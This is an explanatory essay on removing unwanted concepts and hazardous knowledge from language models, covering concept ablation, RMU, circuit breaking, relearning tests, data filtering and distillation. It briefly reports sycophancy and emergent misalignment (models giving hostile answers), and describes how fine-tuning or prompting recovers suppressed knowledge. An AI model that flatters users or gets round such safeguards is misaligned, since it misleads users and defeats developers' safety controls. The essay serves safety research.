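Fel and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this behaviour in a closely related case, where a fixed projection removes a direction from the activations. They analyse a linear network in which an encoder W turns the input x into activations, a projection P removes the unwanted direction, and a final set of weights w produces the output. Let x_b be the unwanted feature and δ the output minus the correct answer. With squared error, the encoder's weights for that feature change at the rate

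−(Pw) · E[δx_b],

where E means the average over the training examples. The projection limits where the new weights can grow, but they still grow as long as the error is correlated with the feature and the output reads something from the remaining directions.

For example, suppose the correct answer is the sum of a bird feature and a background feature, which are independent and have variance one. Unit 1 carries the bird, unit 2 carries the background, and the output adds them. If developers project out unit 2, the output loses the background, so the error δ is −x_b and the average of δx_b is −1. The output still reads unit 1 with a weight of 1, so the formula gives a rate of +1 for the background's weight into unit 1. If each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1, this weight goes from 0 to 0.1, then to 0.19, and approaches 1. Unit 1 then carries both features, and the output is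 correct again.

In this example, the network had no spare copy of the background feature. It rebuilt the feature from the input and added it to a direction that the output already used. Redundancy makes this easier, but a trainable encoder and an uncorrected error are enough for it to happen. This fits the drift that Fel and colleagues saw in Waterbirds under a fixed penalty.

The formula also implies that a projection should keep a feature from returning if the error it leaves is unrelated to that feature. E[δx_b] is then zero, so nothing pushes the network to relearn the feature. This may explain why concept ablation fine-tuning works. Goodfire names that method among its inspirations, along with gradient routing, which confines what a network learns from certain data to certain weights.

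*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method of projecting directions for unwanted concepts out of a language model's activations during fine-tuning. One test was on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. The projection reduced such answers about tenfold without making the model worse at the narrow task.

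This is consistent with Goodfire's claim about pirate talk. A model can learn a narrow task without becoming hostile in general, so blocking the hostile concept leaves little error for training to correct. But a model can't predict pirate sentences well without some representation of pirate talk. To test this explanation, researchers could mix ordinary and pirate solutions in different proportions and measure how quickly pirate talk returns under the same projection. If the explanation is right, pirate talk should return faster as the share of pirate text rises.

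An experiment on sycophancy is one of the easier cases. Fel and colleagues trained the language model OLMo 3 7B with DPO on data that normally makes it more likely to abandon an answer when a user objects. A language model judged fewer than 1% of the training answers to be sycophantic, and filtering the data had little effect. A w²a² penalty on the model's reliance on a sycophancy direction kept sycophancy near its earlier level and preserved most of the gains from training.

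Here, unlike in the experiments on harmfulness, penalising a fixed direction worked as well as penalising a refitted one. The original direction's AUROC for sycophancy fell only from 0.981 to 0.931, and a new linear probe could still detect the concept perfectly. The penalty also worked in models with 13 and 32 billion weights, but versions that added noise along the direction or swapped its value between examples did no better than lowering the learning rate.

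## Unlearning methods tested by further training

In small networks trained by Samanta and colleagues, a penalty silenced one output, but restoring a single bias partly revived it. Language models that Lo and colleagues pruned regained the ability to label place names after a little retraining. Similarly, when developers try to make a model forget hazardous knowledge and it stops giving the right answers, the knowledge may be gone or only harder to reach.

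### How the main methods work

One family of methods raises the loss on the unwanted data. Ordinary training lowers −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next word. These methods raise it, while a second term protects the model's performance on other text:

total loss = −(loss on unwanted data) + α × (loss on other data).

This penalises the model's output without identifying any feature inside it, so it is a direct penalty only in the same loose sense as Samanta and colleagues' output penalty. A small change can satisfy it. For example, lowering a correct date's logit by 6.8 relative to the alternatives is enough to cut its probability from 0.9 to 0.01. The first term's effect on the logit is also proportional to 1 − p, which grows as the answer becomes less likely, so without a strong second term the training can go on damaging the model long after the answer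 has disappeared. Some related methods avoid this by training the model on wrong answers, or by training it to give every answer the same probability.

A second family of methods changes the model's representations of the unwanted data. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the activations at chosen layers towards a random direction on unwanted text and keeps them close to their old values on other text. Circuit breaking trains the activations on unwanted text to be perpendicular to their original values. Both methods directly penalise the representations at particular layers, but perpendicular activations can hold exactly the same information. Suppose a layer's activations change from (a, b) to (−b, a). The dot product of the old and new activations is −ab + ab = 0 on every input, yet rotating the new ones back by 90 degrees restores the originals. The penalty therefore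 allows a solution that keeps all the information, though training may not reach it.

The third family finds the weights, neurons or features that matter most for the unwanted knowledge and changes only those, as Lo and colleagues did when they pruned neurons. This comes closest to a direct penalty on an identified feature, but it leaves unchanged any copies elsewhere in the network. It can also damage other knowledge. In *DriftScope*, Laria, Han and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of making the image generator Stable Diffusion stop producing nudity. MACE, which calculates new weights with a formula, changed the generator's pictures much more than SPM, which adds a small module to suppress the concept. MACE scored 60.8 on FID, a measure of the distance between two sets of images, and SPM scored 3.6. But SPM also had side effects that this average does not show. When the researchers used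 the generator's own pictures as a reference for recognising CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy on one class fell by 18.9 percentage points.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Retraining a model is one way to look for hidden knowledge, but if the new training data contain the forgotten facts, the model can learn them again. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) presents a test designed to avoid this problem.

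The test needs a set of facts that can't be inferred from one another. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help with the year in which Pac-Man came out. After applying an unlearning method to all the facts, evaluators retrain the model on some of them (T) and test it on the rest (V). Retraining on T can't teach the model the facts in V, so if it then answers questions about V correctly, the answers must have still been in its weights. Retraining can bring them back because the model may have learned a general tendency to suppress facts of this kind, which training on T undoes.

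Deeb and Roger also give a formal definition of removal. Suppose a question asks whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the model's weights before unlearning and U(θ) its weights afterwards. The method has removed the fact if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where the mutual information I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if history had been different and the answer were 1949, the weights after unlearning would not differ in any predictable way. A high score on V shows that this condition fails. A low score doesn't prove that it holds, because the model might have hidden each fact separately, in which case practice on some facts would not reveal the others.

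They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, using four sets of multiple-choice questions:

- the years of major events in the 20th century
- general exam questions from MMLU, a common benchmark, grouped so that the groups had little in common
- questions from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks, after removing overlapping questions
- the birth years of invented people, which the model first had to learn by fine-tuning

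Each retraining run used 628 questions, and each test used 157 others. The three unlearning methods were RMU, gradient difference (the formula above) and training on incorrect answers. Deeb and Roger set the strength of each so that the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on material it should keep.

The researchers measured success by the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. The recovery rate was above 88% with every method for all three sets of facts that the model had learned in its original training. Retraining still recovered most of the forgotten dates when they made RMU so strong that accuracy on the material to be kept fell to 25%, so the need to protect other knowledge doesn't fully explain the high recovery rates.

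The recovery rate does not correct for guessing, which gives 25% on questions with four choices. If the original model scored 60% and the unlearned one 53%, the recovery rate would be 88%. Counting only points above guessing, the unlearned model would have recovered 28 of 35, or 80%, which is still most of the knowledge.

For the invented birthdays, the recovery rate was again high for RMU, but it was below 35% for the other two methods. A copy of Llama that had never learned the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining, which would be a recovery rate of about 32% if the original model knew nearly all of them. A rate below 35% is therefore close to what we would expect if the method had removed the facts completely.

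Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. Redundancy could be part of the reason, since a famous date presumably appears in many contexts in the original training data, and the model may store it in more than one way. But the contrast is based on a single set of fine-tuned facts, and the result depended on how the researchers built that set. In an earlier version, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining seemed to recover the forgotten facts. After the researchers removed the duplicates, most of the recovery disappeared.

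They also checked that the test could detect knowledge they knew the model still had. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. Then they froze those layers and trained the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays while keeping others. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays to forget and stayed at 82% on the rest. Retraining on some of the forgotten birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the other forgotten ones to 83%. Because the first half was frozen during unlearning, the later layers must have learned to ignore or block information that the earlier ones still supplied.

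The test works for facts but not for a skill such as programming, which doesn't divide neatly into independent pieces. It also takes more compute than asking the model questions, because evaluators have to try several retraining settings.

### Comparing representations before and after recovery

Knowing how much unlearning changed a model helps us understand its recovery. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models' activations before unlearning, after it and after retraining. In their main experiments, they made Yi-6B, a language model with 6 billion weights, unlearn a collection of scientific abstracts and computer code.

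For a single unlearning request, raising the loss on the unwanted texts lowered the model's accuracy on them from 78.9% to between 58.2% and 65.4%, depending on the learning rate. CKA between the original and unlearned activations stayed close to 1. For several of the unlearning methods, retraining on the same texts restored accuracy to about 77%. Xu and colleagues propose that small changes near the output can greatly reduce accuracy while the rest of the network stays intact. A CKA near 1 fits this explanation, though it would not rule out the loss of a minor feature.

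They then sent the model 100 requests in sequence. The table shows the results of raising the loss without protecting other text, then retraining on all the forgotten texts. The researchers measured changes in the activations by a PCA distance. For each layer, they took the two directions along which the activations originally varied most and measured how far the average activation had moved in that plane. The PCA distance is the average of these distances over the layers.

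| Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after retraining | PCA distance after unlearning | PCA distance after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 133.2 | 104.6 |

At the two lower rates, the model seemed to have forgotten nearly everything, but retraining returned its accuracy and average activations almost to their original levels. At the highest rate, the model did not recover, but its accuracy on the texts it should have retained also fell to zero and returned only to 1.8%, so this was not successful unlearning.

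The PCA distance was a better predictor of whether the model would recover than its accuracy was, but it measures only the average activation. If every activation in a layer moves by the same amount, the distance grows, but the next layer can subtract the shift without losing any information. The scale also differs between models, so a threshold chosen for one could be badly wrong for another. After 100 requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an accuracy of 0.1% at a distance of 1.8, whereas Qwen3-14B still had 75.2% at a distance of 25.9.

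Retraining on the forgotten texts can also teach the model those texts, which may be why accuracy at the two lower rates ended above its original 78.9%. Xu and colleagues suggest instead that unlearning and relearning strengthened the features tied to those texts. They also tried retraining on other data, at a learning rate of 0.000006, with the unlearned model starting at 0% accuracy on the forgotten texts.

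| Amount of retraining data, relative to the forgotten texts | Retrained on forgotten texts | Retrained on texts it should have kept | Retrained on unrelated texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

The last figure, 65.7%, may not be evidence of hidden knowledge. Retraining on unrelated texts can't have taught the model these particular abstracts, but it may have repaired the model's general ability to process text without recovering anything specific to the forgotten ones. A model that had never read the abstracts would probably still do fairly well on them, because scientific abstracts resemble one another and follow the ordinary rules of English. Testing such a model would show how much of the 65.7% needs another explanation.

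Xu and colleagues found one case in which forgetting seemed to last without destroying the model. They raised the loss while using WAGLE, a method that restricts the changes to the most influential weights. After 50 requests, accuracy on the unwanted texts fell to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. The same approach gave similar results in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B. Xu and colleagues call the forgetting "seemingly irreversible". The qualifier is justified because they did not retrain these models on any of the forgotten texts, and a tenth of those texts had been enough for a large recovery in the earlier experiment. The unlearning also lowered Yi-6B's accuracy on the texts it should have kept, from 65.5% to 51.4%.

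### What redundancy can explain

Knowledge that returns quickly may have been in layers that the unlearning method never changed, as in Deeb and Roger's model with half its layers frozen. It may also have survived as copies elsewhere, if the method changed only the weights that seemed most important. But quick recovery doesn't require any of the removed knowledge to have survived, because a model trained on a lot of chemistry will learn a new chemistry fact faster than one trained on none.

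To distinguish surviving knowledge from ordinary fast learning, researchers again need a control model that never saw the unwanted data. Suppose that, after the same retraining, the unlearned model scores 70%, the control 30% and the original model 80%. The control's 30% comes from guessing and from what it learned in retraining. The original model's knowledge adds another 50 points. The unlearned model still gets 40 of those points, so it has kept about 80% of what it was supposed to forget.

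Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used this control to test how much can be learned about a model's weights from its behaviour. They trained a language model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English and a billion of Korean. The control, which they call an oracle, was trained only on the English. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's predictions on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. They did the same with a new network with random weights.

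Next, they trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The model that had once known Korean learned it much faster than the oracle, although the two had started with nearly the same outputs. The new network learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The first model's weights had evidently still held something useful for Korean after it was trained to copy the oracle's behaviour.

That model had also read twice as much text as the oracle, which might have helped it learn any language. A second experiment, on arithmetic, makes this explanation less likely. The model had to forget multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction, and the oracle trained on extra English text in place of the multiplication and division problems. As before, the model that had once known how to multiply and divide relearned these skills much faster than the oracle learned them.

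O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with larger models in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without documents related to biological weapons. They applied circuit breaking to a model trained on the ordinary text, then fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, and its knowledge of the unwanted topics quickly returned. The models that had never seen the removed documents did not improve on those topics after the same fine-tuning. The articles therefore can't have taught the knowledge, so it must have survived the circuit breaking.

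None of these comparisons shows where the knowledge survived. To find out, researchers could repeat the retraining on T while allowing only a few layers to change at a time, then test on V. It is harder to tell whether the network had spare copies of the knowledge or a single copy that the edit missed. Researchers would have to switch off the suspected copies one at a time and then together, as they do with backup attention heads.

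### Removing the data before training

Later training cannot uncover knowledge that a model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether developers could keep a model from learning unwanted knowledge by filtering its training data.

The researchers first used a language model to list keywords from 24,453 scientific documents on the unwanted topics. They kept documents with fewer than two of these keywords, about 92% of the total, without further checks. A small classifier could then judge which of the rest were harmless. Running it took an estimated 0.83% of the computation needed to train the language model. For the main phase of training, on 500 billion tokens, the researchers did not use the classifier and removed every document flagged by the keywords from the filtered models' data. For the final 50 billion tokens, they used the classifier to keep harmless flagged documents in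 one version but not in the other.

Measuring the result was difficult because language models can often guess the answers to multiple-choice questions. On the biology part of WMDP, always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, but they performed about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

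O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the unwanted topics, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models substantially resisted this training, whereas earlier methods applied after training had failed within several hundred steps. The test is severe because the text contains the kind of knowledge that the filter removed, so some improvement on those topics would not have meant that the filter had failed.

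The filter itself takes few resources to run, but developers have to choose the unwanted topics before training begins. If they discover a problem later, they have to train a new model from scratch. The tested models were also fairly weak, because the researchers stopped training the unfiltered one when it reached about 50% on the public WMDP biology questions. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from related knowledge, which a keyword filter can't remove without also removing much of ordinary biology.

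Adding false information did not improve on filtering. The researchers had another language model rewrite, with errors, the scientific documents they had used to draw up the keyword list, and mixed these versions into the final phase of training. This often raised the trained model's scores rather than lowering them. The researchers suggest that the false documents familiarised the model with the subject's vocabulary, which helped it to guess.

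### Starting again with a new network

Lee and colleagues tried to get the benefit of filtering without labelling the training data. They applied an ordinary unlearning method to one network (the teacher), then trained a second, randomly initialised network (the student) to copy its predictions, a process called distillation. The student is trained only on the teacher's outputs, so it should not acquire knowledge that the teacher has but never uses in its predictions.

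In tests with three unlearning methods, on both Korean and arithmetic, the distilled students relearned the unwanted skill much more slowly than models that had only been through unlearning. In some cases they were nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data. This fits the earlier point that a network trained from new random weights has no old solution nearby.

The benefit of distillation depends on the teacher, however, because the student can learn any part of the unwanted skill that remains in the teacher's predictions. On arithmetic, where the unwanted skill was multiplication and division, RMU left the teacher with 6.8% accuracy on those problems and 62% on addition and subtraction. Another method, which pushed the model towards equal probabilities on the unwanted problems, left 1.3% and 80%. Distilling the RMU model gave a smaller improvement than distilling the other model.

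Training a new student is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). It damages a copy of the unlearned network instead of starting from random weights, then repairs it by distillation. Each weight θ becomes

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where N is a random starting weight, α controls the damage and β scales the noise. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, every weight shrinks by half and gains noise at a twentieth of its usual starting size. With α = 1 and β = 1, nothing of the old network remains. More damage makes relearning slower but requires more computation to repair.

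At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% of the computation that retraining needed, and required labels for only 0.01% of the original training data. That is still far more computation than an ordinary unlearning method uses. The paper also reports that UNDO made unlearning more robust on WMDP, a more realistic test. Separating Korean from English is probably easier than separating dangerous biology from useful biology, since a single biology paper can contain both. UNDO adds the least computation for developers who already plan to distil their model, for instance to make a smaller version that costs less to run.

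Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, tries to isolate unwanted knowledge during the original training. Developers mark the unwanted data so that it updates only a reserved part of the network, which they can delete afterwards. In principle, this prevents spare copies from forming elsewhere. Unmarked documents about the same subject can still update the whole network, though, so the result depends on how much of what the network learns from them ends up in the reserved part.

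### When hiding knowledge is enough

Many users can reach a model only through a company's website or software interface, so they can't change its weights. For these users, the company may not need to remove dangerous knowledge if it can reliably prevent the model from revealing it. The company can also monitor what users ask and block suspicious answers. Deeb and Roger accept this argument in principle, and say that removal is more than safety strictly requires.

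They object that reliability is hard to establish. Evaluators can't try every prompt, and a model that resists one set of attacks may fail against another. They cite earlier work in which people found prompts that recovered hazardous knowledge from a model trained with RMU, although it had resisted many automated attacks. Xu and colleagues tried four ways of recovering knowledge from the unlearned Yi-6B model without retraining it, including rephrased questions and examples in the prompt, and none raised its accuracy above 0.03%. But that model had lost its accuracy completely, so its failure to answer is little evidence of whether a useful model would reveal unlearned knowledge.

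The argument is also weaker if a company lets customers fine-tune its model. O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking, so a customer could accidentally bring back the hidden knowledge.

Hiding knowledge is much less useful in open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. Developers can't monitor how people use these models, or withdraw existing copies if someone finds a way to recover the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones by only six to twelve months. This strengthens the case for filtering the data or distilling an unlearned model before release.

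Filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that a user supplies. When the researchers put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. They point out that someone who can find such documents may not gain much from the model, and that a company could take advantage of this by giving only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it worse at using the abstracts, but none of the combinations they tested resisted evaluators who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstracts.
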